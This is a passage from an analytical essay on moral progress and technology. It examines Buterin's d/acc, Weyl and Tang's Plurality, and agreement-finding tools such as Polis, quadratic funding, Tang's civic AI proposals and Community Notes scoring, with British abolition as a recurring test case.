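Buterin describes the protector most clearly in a later restatement, *d/acc* (2025), where he warns that in a world that favors attack, someone may pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. Thomas Hobbes used much the same reasoning in the seventeenth century to recommend obedience to a sovereign. Buterin accepts much of Hobbes's account of how fear affects people, but concludes that they should make the world less frightening.

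Premise 4 is false as a general rule. British voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, two months after victory in Europe. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, which Buterin explains with the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Even a despot had limited attention and relied on local agents, so opponents could usually find somewhere to regroup. With AI, a despot could watch every place at once. Buterin describes how the Russian authorities let a protest take place, identify the participants by facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. Robot armies would also replace soldiers who might refuse orders. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that a political elite of that size could run a country by similar methods.

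*My techno-optimism* does not explain how morals improve, but it comes closest in a passage on why freedom is valuable. Buterin grants that another person's way of life can cause real pain and disgust, but thinks that trying to agree on which kinds of disgust justify action is usually worse than putting up with "weirdos and jerks". He reached this view partly through Gitcoin. After people complained that Twitter influencers were among the top earners in its fourth round, he proposed adding the negative payments that he and his co-authors had discussed in 2018. Many people hated the proposal, and he concluded that decentralized groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones.

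Defensive technology reduces the need to punish. If people can easily block what they don't want to read, they have less reason to fight over censorship. If vaccines arrive quickly, the authorities have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. This suggests a theory of moral progress that Buterin never quite states, in which people who feel safe can tolerate dissenters, who can then safely go on arguing and living differently until others see that they were right. The theory resembles John Stuart Mill's thinking, and the 2025 restatement mentions him, though for his emphasis on education alongside liberty.

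But many moral minorities want to change what other people do more than they want to be left alone. Abolitionists could already avoid slave-grown sugar themselves, but they wanted to stop other people from owning slaves.

### Switzerland, Zomia and castles

Buterin's favorite example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold a lot of power, referendums settle major questions, and many people don't know who the president is. He credits political skill and the mountains. But Swiss liberty also owes something to successful attacks. The mountains did not stop a French army from overrunning the country in 1798, and Bern lost Vaud, whose people it had ruled as subjects. The modern federal state followed a short civil war in 1847, in which the majority of cantons defeated a league of seven Catholic ones.

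Women's suffrage in Switzerland is a better test of whether local self-rule improves morals. Swiss men rejected it in a national referendum in 1959, but Vaud and Neuchâtel gave women the vote in cantonal elections that year. Women gained the vote in federal elections in 1971. Appenzell Innerrhoden kept them out of cantonal elections until the federal court overruled it in 1990. Local freedom let some cantons try a moral reform early, but it also let one hold out for three decades after others had shown that the reform worked.

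James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes the inhabitants of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, largely as people who had escaped from valley states that taxed, conscripted and enslaved them. Scott says his account stops applying after the Second World War, because roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. That fits premise 5 well. But the hills had also sheltered slaveholders. Some hill peoples raided for slaves and kept them, and in the 1920s British expeditions went into the Kachin hills of northern Burma to free slaves in areas that the colonial government had barely administered.

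In the 2025 restatement, Buterin says he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not like the castles of medieval lords. He was right to add this, because castles were excellent defenses that only lords could afford, and they let a lord defy his king and bully his peasants. Kings later acquired heavy cannon that could knock the walls down, so better means of attack weakened many small tyrants and strengthened a few large ones. Premise 2 therefore needs protection that ordinary people can afford and control themselves. An air filter meets this condition. Starlink meets it only in part, because a single company runs it, and in 2022 that company declined to extend coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea.

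He also cites the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones. He suggests that human flourishing is best served where trade is easy and invasion is difficult. Eighteenth-century Britain had both conditions and was among the freest countries in Europe, but its ships carried more enslaved Africans that century than any other nation's.

### Can anyone tell which side a technology favors?

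Political scientists have studied the offense-defense balance for decades, mainly to explain wars. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that states can make themselves safer without frightening their neighbors if defense has the advantage and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Neither condition is easy to check. In 1914, for example, many European generals expected attacks to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches favored the defenders, and millions of soldiers died.

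Nielsen expects similar trouble with Buterin's categories. Countries with nuclear weapons usually say the weapons are for defense. A country could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that wouldn't make the vaccine an offensive technology. Buterin admits that some technologies will fall on both sides, but replies that concepts like freedom also have fuzzy edges and are still useful. This reply is reasonable for air filters but weaker for AI, where the hard cases may be the most important ones.

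The balance can also depend on how much each side invests. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both models, increasing both sides' investment helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. If a border is thinly guarded, adding a few troops to each side mainly gives the invader more ways through the gaps. With enough troops, the defender can cover the whole line.

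A toy example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only those flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

100 × p × (1 − p)

There are nine usable flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, nine again at 0.9, and about one at 0.99. AI that finds flaws for everybody would therefore make the program less safe at first and much safer later. For d/acc, this suggests that a general spread of capability may end up favoring defense, even if nobody labels technologies correctly, as long as society survives the middle stage. But this depends on the number of flaws being finite. Nobody can patch every way to deceive a person, and there may be no end to the pathogens that someone could design.

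Nielsen's main worry is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could threaten civilization and is trivially easy to make once somebody knows how. People have usually dealt with dangerous technologies by noticing the harm and responding, as they did with ozone depletion, and he sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that feedback. He thinks the only sensible way to govern a recipe for ruin would be to remain ignorant of it. If such recipes exist, d/acc would be a good start but not enough, and someone would have to decide what knowledge to keep from everyone else.

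### Does safety make people more moral?

Buterin's argument shows at most that safety leaves room for moral change. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a reason to think that safety also encourages it. They argue that human moral psychology evolved to respond to its surroundings. People tend to limit moral concern to their own group where strangers are likely to bring violence, disease or competition for scarce resources, and can extend it more safely where those threats recede. If they are right, defensive technologies such as air filters may contribute slightly to moral progress by making strangers less dangerous. Buterin's essay doesn't make this argument, but it would support his case.

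There is some evidence that safety makes people more tolerant. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys from many countries to argue that people who grow up in secure and prosperous conditions are more tolerant of outsiders and unconventional lives. But secure countries also tend to have better schools and courts, so it's hard to tell how much safety itself contributes. The evidence on disease is mixed. *Parasite stress and pathogen avoidance relate to distinct dimensions of political ideology* (Tybur et al., 2016) studied 30 countries and found that exposure to parasites correlated more strongly with respect for traditional norms than with support for barriers between groups.

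War has sometimes had the opposite effect from the one the theory predicts. Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue in *The Unsteady March* (1999) that Black Americans made their greatest gains when the United States needed them to fight a major war and justified the war in terms of equality. Buchanan and Powell could answer that a common enemy enlarges the group that people count as their own. That may be true, but if safety and danger can both widen moral concern, the theory predicts little without further detail. British abolition is similarly ambiguous. The campaign faltered in the 1790s when revolution in France alarmed the governing class, which fits the theory, but Parliament then banned the slave trade during the war with Napoleon.

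By contrast, Elizabeth Anderson's account of contention suggests that making the powerful feel safe may be a mistake if they correct their moral errors only under pressure. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 frightened British politicians, and emancipation came less than two years later. The two accounts may be compatible if the wider public needs to feel safe enough to care about strangers, while those who profit from a wrong need to feel that they can't carry on. D/acc aims to make the public feel safe, but it does not put pressure on those who profit from a wrong, and it may make that pressure harder to apply.

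Beliefs about danger matter as well. Buchanan and Powell note that leaders can revive narrow loyalties by persuading people that outsiders threaten them. Many citizens of a very well defended country could still be frightened, so on this theory, information defense would matter at least as much for moral progress as missile shields or vaccines.

### Strong defense for slaveholders

Defensive technology protects whoever has it. If the Jamaican planters of 1833 had owned cheap weapons that could keep out the Royal Navy, Britain could not have forced them to obey the Abolition Act. Buterin partly concedes this when he writes that the absence of a distant power can leave room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress". He treats this drawback as worth accepting because a bad central power can do much more harm.

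The history of slavery supports that judgment more than the case of the planters suggests. Most of the people whom European ships carried across the Atlantic had first lost their freedom in African wars, raids and kidnappings. If West African villages had been able to defend themselves easily in 1700, far fewer people would have been captured for the trade. People in what is now Benin built the village of Ganvié on stilts in a lake, according to local tradition to escape slave raiders. The effect of easy defense depends heavily on which wrongs already exist when it arrives. It would probably have prevented a great deal of slavery, but it would also have made existing slavery harder to end from outside.

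A defender of d/acc could reply that victims can leave. Easy defense gives fugitives somewhere to go, as Zomia did, and an oppressive community may have to treat people better or lose them. In Jamaica, escaped slaves known as Maroons held the mountains so well that the British made peace with them in 1739. The treaty recognized their freedom but required them to return later runaways and help put down revolts. Exit worked for those who had already left, but they secured their freedom by helping to keep others enslaved. Victims also have to reach the border before they can leave, and an owner would stop most of them with cheap cameras and locks, which the owner would also call defensive technologies.

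Another reply appeals to the democratic d, but it depends on who decides which people count as "everyone". Buterin doesn't want defenses to protect small tyrannies, and a community that gave everyone a vote would not vote to enslave half its members. However, Jamaica had an elected assembly that excluded the enslaved majority, and Switzerland held referendums in which women could not vote. An outside power could solve the problem by requiring every protected community to include all its people, but it would have to enforce this against communities with excellent defenses, and d/acc is supposed to make that kind of power less necessary.

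Outsiders can also apply pressure without invading. They can argue, refuse to trade, or pay wrongdoers to stop, and d/acc allows all of these. I think this is the most promising reply.

The sugar boycott hurt the trade but did not end it. The owners who accepted compensation in 1833 knew that Parliament could free their slaves anyway. They could have asked for much more, or refused to sell, if they had had secure defenses.

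Animals are in a worse position than any human victim, since they can't use defensive technology, vote, or leave. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls the harm people do to animals for meat the largest moral catastrophe for which humans are now to blame, and hopes that widely available meat made without animals will end it this century. This would be moral progress in the broad sense but perhaps not in Buchanan and Powell's narrow one, since people could switch to save money without changing their minds about animals. Technology can also make a wrong more profitable. The cotton gin of 1793 made cleaning cotton much cheaper, and slavery in the American South grew enormously.

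### Who would keep building it?

Nielsen observes that much of the greatest progress came from social ideas such as voting and civil rights, which technology sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. D/acc needs a social idea too, because the market undersupplies safety. A person who filters the air in a crowded room protects everyone in it but can't charge them for it. Nielsen notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin says little in 2023 about how to change these incentives. He relies largely on persuading developers, and offers them something to build, whereas the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. Nielsen returned to the problem in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), where he asks how a civilization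 can supply enough safety while still benefiting from science.

D/acc relies on persuasion that has to outlast the people who began it. It succeeds only if developers keep choosing protective technologies and their peers keep admiring them for it, perhaps for centuries, while rivals who build whatever is most profitable grow richer. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but markets reward the people who take part in them. A culture of restraint without such rewards would probably fade. To survive, it would have to teach each generation that the founders were right about which technologies are good, without making that judgment the one moral view that nobody may challenge.

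## The Plurality book of 2024 and its account of difference

In *Plurality* (2024), Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang would rather help groups work together than help them keep out people they don't want to deal with, as d/acc would. They describe a path between techno-libertarianism and centralized control of AI, and call it technology for collaboration across social difference. They wrote the book with dozens of volunteers and gave up the copyright, so anyone may copy or rewrite it. Critics can submit changes, and the community plans to decide on them partly by the voting methods that Weyl and Tang recommend. The book is about cooperation rather than moral progress, but its account of difference implies a good deal about how moral views improve.

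### Two outlooks with a common mistake

*Plurality* rejects technocracy, the hope that experts with powerful AI will manage society for everyone's benefit. It also rejects libertarianism, which here means the hope that individuals can escape most institutions by trading on markets and networks that nobody controls.

In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, Weyl and Tang connect these hopes with the main recent trends in technology. AI lets small groups of engineers, mostly from similar backgrounds, set rules for billions of people, and it makes surveillance cheaper. Cryptocurrencies and social media weaken the ties that let people act together. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between authoritarian rule and social collapse, and Weyl and Tang think technology is narrowing it from both sides.

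In *What is ⿻?*, a chapter named after the book's symbol of overlapping squares, Weyl and Tang trace both of these seemingly opposite outlooks to "monist atomism". On this view, society consists of individuals and a single whole, and people argue only about how much authority each should have. Churches, unions and neighborhoods then matter only as tools for individuals or obstacles to the government.

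*Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022) had already extended this complaint to knowledge. Economics starts from rational individuals and sociology from collective meanings, so their premises conflict. Attempts to combine two fields have usually produced a third, such as behavioral economics, and left the original two in place. Weyl concludes that no single rational scheme can identify the best social order.

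In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), Buterin explains the book and stresses that it treats connections between people as things in their own right. Under a voting rule based on this idea, the result would depend on how many people support a proposal and how those supporters are related to each other.

### Overlapping circles

The word plurality comes from Hannah Arendt, who wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that "men, not Man, live on the earth". Arendt mainly meant that every person is unique and can start something nobody expected. Weyl and Tang use the word more loosely, applying it to overlapping groups.

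*Plurality* takes its idea of overlapping groups from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, whose work it discusses in *Connected Society*. A villager may live, work and worship with the same few families, while someone in a city works with one circle, worships with another and campaigns with a third. If the city has 20 trades, 10 churches and 5 parties, there are 1,000 possible combinations, so she shares hers with few of her neighbors. Simmel thought people become individuals largely by belonging to many groups, whereas libertarians tend to see groups as a threat to individuality. In his account of how new groups form, the workers and feminists of his time needed halls or newspapers of their own to discover what they had in common, and shared secrets strengthened the bond.

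In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey offered a test of who should decide a question, arguing that a public consists of the people whose lives an activity affects. Railways and radio kept creating publics that matched no existing border, and the old institutions obstructed them. Weyl and Tang use "mirrors" for leaders who make a new public aware of itself. Thomas Clarkson fits the description, since he and his colleagues circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed British sugar buyers what they were paying for. By Dewey's test, enslaved people belonged to the public that should have decided about slavery, and the colonial assemblies that excluded them weren't democratic at all. But someone has to judge whom an activity affects, and planters would have said that slavery concerned only them.

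Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources. As the political scientist Barbara Allen (2013) explains, Ostrom showed that people can organize themselves to sustain such resources, contrary to the theory that they inevitably overuse them. The successful groups she studied usually made their own rules, watched each other and punished first offenses lightly. Weyl says his view could also accurately be called "polycentrism", a term that Ostrom and her husband Vincent made well known. He wants each group to handle the matters that mainly concern it, and wider bodies to deal with relations between groups. But Ostrom's fishermen all had an interest in saving the fish, while a planter and an enslaved worker had no comparable interest in common.

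### Difference as fuel

Tang describes conflict as geothermal energy that people can tap, where others see a volcano to flee from. In *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, Weyl and Tang extend the comparison to oil fires, which people feared and tried to put out before they learned to build engines that use the fuel. They think disagreement can likewise destroy things or do useful work, depending on the institutions around it.

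Weyl and Tang expect cooperation to reduce the differences that make it productive, much as running an engine evens out the temperature difference it needs. Suppose two groups can each produce 10 units of something alone, but 30 together. The extra 10 comes from their differences. If working together makes them more alike, their next project may yield only 25. Similarly, couples grow alike, global trade spreads the same products everywhere, and political consensus can make party politics less creative.

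So institutions also have to renew difference. Weyl and Tang point out that contact often creates new differences as it wears down old ones. Cooks who combine two cuisines may invent a third, and children of a close marriage grow up to disagree with both parents. They admit that none of this is inevitable, and ask designers to prefer tools that allow more difference and more cooperation at once. One example is approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, so a new party can run without splitting anyone's vote. Weyl and Tang concede that approval voting could also produce a race toward mediocrity.

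Weyl and Tang's main quantitative evidence comes from the economist Oded Galor, who argues that societies have grown richer largely by making productive use of their diversity. This evidence supports their case less than they suggest. In a 2013 paper, Galor and Quamrul Ashraf used genetic diversity as their measure, estimating it partly from a population's migratory distance from East Africa, and concluded that both too little and too much diversity held back development. Some geneticists and anthropologists rejected the whole approach. Growth is also not the same as moral progress. Slavery in eighteenth-century Jamaica brought together people from two continents and many societies in very productive work. Weyl and Tang could reply that gains from cooperation count only by the standards of those who take part. The enslaved would certainly have judged the arrangement a loss, but this reply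 depends on counting them as participants, which their enslavers did not do.

### How cooperation might improve morals

Economists often judge a policy by a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one number. Weyl and Tang decline to supply such a formula. They argue that the more deeply people connect with others unlike themselves, the more likely they are to find out what was wrong with their first idea of the good. Anyone who fixes the formula in advance will keep maximizing that first idea, including whatever was wrong with it.

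The book's account of difference is probably the closest it comes to a theory of moral learning. It assumes that each group has noticed something the others missed, and that people learn what they have missed more by working with others than by reasoning alone. Better moral views would then come from cooperation between groups, and no group could know in advance what those views would be.

Weyl adds a statistical reason to trust agreement between groups. Members of the same group tend to make the same mistakes, so the hundredth member's opinion adds little. Suppose that each person's judgment has an error with variance 1 (a measure of how widely errors scatter), and that the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of 0.5. The average judgment of *n* members then has an error variance of

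(1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) / *n*

For 100 members this comes to 0.505. The average of two people from unrelated groups has a variance of 0.5, so it is slightly more reliable than the average of the hundred. The numbers are invented, but they show why Weyl gives extra weight to a view that very different groups share.

The argument fails if different groups make the same mistake. In 1750 the Church of England's missionary society owned a plantation in Barbados with hundreds of enslaved workers. Agreement between bishops and planters that slavery was acceptable was poor evidence for that view, even though they looked like separate groups.

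The founding of the abolition campaign supports Weyl and Tang better. Nine of the twelve founders of the London society were Quakers, who strongly opposed slavery but could not sit in Parliament because they refused to swear oaths. Anglicans such as Clarkson and William Wilberforce could reach people who distrusted Quakers. But the Quakers had developed their convictions in a close community that expelled members for marrying outsiders. This suggests that a new moral claim may need to develop somewhat apart from the wider society before it can benefit from cooperation.

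Overlap is also meant to make power safer. Weyl compares a faction that takes over a state to a cancer and, following James Madison, wants to stop any closely connected group from capturing several institutions at once. Crossing loyalties also help, since soldiers ordered to fire on strikers may refuse if their brothers belong to the union. Ashutosh Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002) compared Indian cities and found less rioting between Hindus and Muslims where both belonged to the same associations, though peace may also have helped such associations survive.

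These two arguments are in tension, because agreement between groups is good evidence only if the groups have little influence on each other, whereas power is supposedly safest when members of different groups mix. In one of Weyl's models of network security, an attack spreads along the links between computers, and a moral error can presumably spread through a society similarly. The missionary society linked the Church to the planters, but the link restrained neither.

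### A score for abolition

By definition, most people reject a moral minority's claim, so a system that rewards agreement will tend to rank that claim below a compromise that leaves the wrong in place.

Suppose Britons had used Polis to discuss slavery in 1790, and it had sorted them into two groups, one sympathetic to the planters and one to the abolitionists. Apart from a small correction, Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. The numbers in this example are invented.

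| Statement | Planters' sympathizers who agree | Abolitionists' sympathizers who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament should end slavery | 10% | 95% | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Owners should treat slaves more mildly | 70% | 80% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |

Milder treatment beats abolition by almost six to one.

Abolition might have lost an ordinary vote in 1790 too, but people can win an ordinary vote later by changing enough minds. Suppose the abolitionists' sympathizers grow from 10 percent of participants to 90 percent. Total support for abolition rises from 18.5 percent to 86.5 percent, but its score stays at 0.095, because those who still side with the planters haven't changed their minds. To beat milder treatment, abolition would need the support of about 59 percent of that group. (In practice the software would keep redrawing the groups, and the planters would lose their veto once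 they were too few to form one.)

Letting enslaved people take part would not solve the problem. If they formed a third group and 99 percent of them backed abolition, abolition would score 0.094. Polis participants judge each statement separately, so most enslaved people would probably also agree with milder treatment. If 90 percent did, milder treatment would score 0.504 and still win easily.

Something similar happened without software in 1792, when Henry Dundas proposed adding the word "gradually" to a motion to abolish the slave trade. The House of Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85, and the trade continued for another fifteen years. Historians disagree about whether immediate abolition had any chance at the time, so the compromise may not have caused the delay, but it let members vote for abolition while the trade continued. In 1823 the government adopted milder treatment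 of slaves as its policy, which the colonial assemblies largely resisted.

A low score may also change what people ask for. If officials act on the statements at the top of the list, abolitionists who want results will learn to write statements about milder treatment instead. Their actual claim gradually disappears from the discussion without anyone censoring it.

Weyl and Tang worry that cooperation will wear away differences, but the abolitionists' view in this example may survive indefinitely without ever being able to win. Moral contest requires that a prevailing view can lose, and giving its last defenders a veto makes its defeat much harder.

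### Mouffe's case for lasting conflict

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe would object to any search for agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus rests on power and excludes someone. Whoever defines which opinions are reasonable has already won part of the argument, and a procedure that looks neutral makes this hard to see. She also thinks that groups define themselves partly against other groups, so discussion cannot remove the division between "us" and "them". In her view, democracy can at best turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to fight.

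In *On the Political* (2005), Mouffe adds that conflict returns in worse forms when the main parties stop offering real alternatives. Her examples include Austria, where the two largest parties had governed together for long periods and Jörg Haider's Freedom Party presented itself as the only opposition. Immigration and economic change also helped parties like his, so it is hard to know how much of their success was due to consensus between the main parties.

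On Mouffe's view, the abolitionists needed to beat the planters rather than find a statement the planters could accept. They largely succeeded. In the election of 1832, campaigners pressed candidates to pledge support for immediate emancipation, and many defenders of the West Indian planters lost their seats. Parliament passed the Abolition Act the following year. Bridging had helped Quakers and Anglicans form an alliance, but they went ahead without waiting for the planters to join.

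Mouffe has less to say about how anyone could tell that the right side had won. She also does not want every conflict to last. The adversaries in her theory must all accept liberty and equality, however differently they interpret them, so slaveholders would be excluded from the contest. Somebody has to decide who is excluded, and that decision may exclude a moral minority. Mouffe accepts that this is an exercise of power, and asks only that people admit it and keep the decision open to challenge.

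Henry Farrell makes a related complaint in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, on the blog Programmable Mutter. He and Hahrie Han argue that people who write about AI and democracy often leave out politics, meaning struggles over power and resources. Farrell doesn't name Plurality. He mainly criticizes small representative panels that discuss how an AI company's models should behave and then disband. Drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, he compares such a panel to a map, which can be accurate without giving anyone the authority to act. The company can ignore any conclusion it finds inconvenient.

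### Maps, money and separate halls

A defender of Plurality can reply that Polis, besides ranking statements by agreement, maps the opinion groups and lists the statements that set each one apart. With such a map, an abolitionist in 1790 could have seen that many strangers agreed with her, and a minority that knows its own size can organize. A member of Parliament could have seen that the country was divided. This is a good answer to the charge that Polis hides conflict, but it doesn't answer Farrell, because even a clear map of an injured minority doesn't oblige anyone to help.

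The other reply is that Plurality includes rules that reward intensity. Under quadratic voting, a few people who care a great deal can defeat many who care little, so abolitionists might lose on Polis and win on a quadratic ballot. (Planters cared a great deal too.) But Weyl supports a refinement that would weaken this advantage for exactly the kind of group that starts a moral movement. The square in the formula for quadratic funding expands into two parts:

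(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² = the sum of all the gifts + 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors

If the twelve founders of the London society each give a pound, their gifts come to 12 pounds. Each of their 66 pairs adds 2 pounds, so the total is 12 + 132 = 144 pounds. Weyl cites a 2019 proposal by Buterin to shrink the pair terms for people who are close to each other, since friends already care about each other's interests and the usual formula would give them too much. If the organizers treated the twelve as one tight group and removed the pair terms entirely, the founders would get back only their own 12 pounds.

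Weyl wants this result because it favors causes with supporters from many parts of society. But new moral claims often begin among friends. He recognizes that such rules in effect tax close relationships and give people a reason to hide them. He doubts that many people would hide them, since those ties are valuable, except in heavily persecuted groups.

Simmel's separate halls and newspapers offer a more promising answer. Weyl wants groups to govern their own affairs, answer to their members, and form and dissolve freely. A moral minority could then develop its claim in its own meetings, where nobody scores it for agreement with outsiders, and look for allies when it was ready. Bridging would apply only to decisions that groups have to make together. But slavery was such a decision, and the abolitionists eventually had to try to defeat their opponents instead of seeking agreement with them.

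### Tang's civic AI

As digital minister, Tang was already applying these ideas to the values of AI systems. In 2023 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the "alignment assemblies" of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. In these assemblies, members of the public discuss how AI should behave. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) objects that a few people in a few companies choose the training data, set the goals and decide what counts as good behavior for a system that billions of people use. Tang compares them with the central moderation teams of the 2010s, whose rules failed to stop military propaganda against the Rohingya on Facebook in Myanmar. Tang's remedy is "attentiveness", which means giving people real and continuing power to steer the technologies that affect them.

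Tang's main example is the citizens' assembly that Taiwan used against scam advertisements featuring AI-generated celebrities. In *Communal AI for a Plural World*, Tang (2025) blames the scams partly on safeguards designed by private labs outside Taiwan that knew little about what local people expected. The example is persuasive about the value of local knowledge, but it reveals little about moral minorities because hardly anyone defends fraud in public.

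The proposals in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* fall under three headings:

- Companies would publish the rules for their models in plain language and keep a record of every change. A model could cite the rule behind an answer, so that outsiders could check whether the company keeps its promises.
- Governments would make it easier to leave. Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media companies to let users take their data and connections elsewhere, and similar laws could cover AI.
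- Communities would have assistants tuned to their own history, dialect and norms. Developers would train these partly by "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which rewards a model for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

These rest on the "6-Pack of Care", six practices that Tang developed with Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The practices draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into stages. Someone has to notice a need, take responsibility for it, do the work competently and check how the person who received the care responds. Tronto later added a further stage, in which a whole society arranges its care consistently with justice and equality. Tang puts attentiveness first because the other practices depend on noticing who needs help. AI works faster than any human overseer, and ordinary elections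 offer a choice only every few years, so Tang wants institutions that keep learning and correcting themselves.

In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) make a parallel proposal for social media. They argue that platforms use social ties to select content and weaken those ties by maximizing engagement for advertisers. They want platforms to treat stronger ties as one of their products.

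Tang's recent work changes Plurality in two ways that matter for moral contest. First, it adds a condition to the basic decentralist answer of spreading capable AI widely, which is that the people who use the AI must also have a say in how it behaves. In *Reframing Impact*, Tang (2026) warns that a country can own its data and computers and still lose "the sovereignty of alignment" if someone elsewhere decides how its AI behaves. A thousand groups that run the same model with the same built-in values may become less morally varied than they were before they adopted it.

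Care ethics also changes who has a claim to attention. The original program mostly serves groups that already have opinions and can vote, give money or bargain. Care ethics starts from need, so a worker's injury deserves a response whether or not the planters agree that it matters. Animals and infants can need care without holding any opinion. In principle, this helps those whom a bridging score serves worst. But it also requires powerful people to notice needs that they profit from ignoring, and Elizabeth Anderson's history of slavery suggests that they rarely do this until someone forces them.

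The proposed training method also goes back to rewarding agreement. If developers had trained an assistant on answers that both planters and moderate reformers in Jamaica found reasonable, it would probably have recommended milder treatment of enslaved people rather than abolition. Tuning it to the colony's norms could have been even worse, since slaveholders had the power to define them. Tang hopes that assemblies which pass communal norms to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will reduce bias and monoculture. The assemblies may well do that globally while strengthening the majority's norms in each place.

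Tang also uses the phrase "reverse alignment", the subject of a talk in August 2026 (archive.tw, 2026). Tang rejects taming AI to serve whatever people happen to value, and instead wants society's institutions to become distributed like the internet. This at least treats present values as changeable, unlike AI that simply follows instructions. But people who reshape their institutions to suit a technology give its makers a good deal of influence over the result.

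Simmel's overlapping circles suggest a partial safeguard. A Quaker in a slave colony could consult her meeting's assistant as well as the colony's, and notice where their answers differed. Laws that let people move their data would help her only if another community would run an assistant for her and her neighbors did not punish her for using it. An enslaved person would need an owner's permission to use either assistant.

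## Trials of agreement-finding systems, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, two social networks, two AI laboratories and two governments tried systems that look for agreement among people who disagree. Finding agreement that already exists can make a society easier to govern. But a moral minority needs other people to hear its claim and some of them to change their minds. The organizers rarely measured whether either happened.

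### How Community Notes scores a note

In January 2021, Twitter (now X) began piloting Birdwatch, which it later renamed Community Notes. Contributors wrote notes on posts they thought misleading, and other contributors rated the notes helpful or unhelpful. At first, Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favorable, a rule that an organized group could exploit. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, describe the rule that replaced it.

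The new rule predicts every rating, counting helpful as 1 and unhelpful as 0:

predicted rating = μ + *r* + *n* + (*v* × *w*)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, *r* is the rater's leniency, and *n* is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint *v* by the note's viewpoint *w*. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without any data on who is on the left or the right. Raters who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints.

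Only *n* counts toward whether a note is displayed. The general tendency is the same for every note, and leniency describes the rater rather than the note. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the approval that people give their own side. *n* measures the remaining approval, which neither leniency nor partisanship explains.

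Suppose three left-leaning raters each have a viewpoint of −1 and one right-leaning rater has a viewpoint of 1. None is unusually lenient or strict, and μ is 0.5. They rate three notes.

| Note | Three left-leaning raters | One right-leaning rater | Favorable ratings | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.33 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

For note A, the left-leaning ratings require 0.5 + *n* − *w* = 1, and the right-leaning rating requires 0.5 + *n* + *w* = 0. Adding the two equations gives *n* = 0, so the model puts all of A's success down to partisanship. Note B has the same share of favorable ratings, but they came from both sides. Its left-leaning ratings average 0.67, and the same calculation gives *n* = 0.33. The threshold for display was 0.40, so only note C would appear. (The real software needed at least five ratings for a note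 and estimated all the numbers together. It also penalized large values of μ, *r* and *n* five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it explained as much as it could by viewpoint before it gave a note any credit.)

To keep careless or hostile raters from affecting the scores, the 2022 version of Twitter's system also ignored people whose early ratings matched notes' provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters. But the test treated habitual dissenters much like careless raters. An abolitionist in 1790 who kept rejecting notes that most people on both sides approved would have lost her influence on the scores, even if she was right every time.

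The 2022 model would also have no way to represent what members of a minority share if they come from both sides of the main political division. It gave each person a single viewpoint number, because a second one barely improved its predictions. In the United States that number largely separates left from right. Opponents of factory farming come from both sides, so the model would treat them as ordinary partisans with some odd ratings.

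### What the notes changed

Wojcik and colleagues tested the new rule in surveys that showed some Twitter users a misleading post with a note and others the same post without one. In December 2021, people who saw notes picked by the new rule were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post's main claim, compared with 22 percent for notes picked by the old 84 percent rule. In April 2022, with a new set of 46 notes and almost 16,000 respondents, the new rule's effect was about 26 percent and did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a later test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

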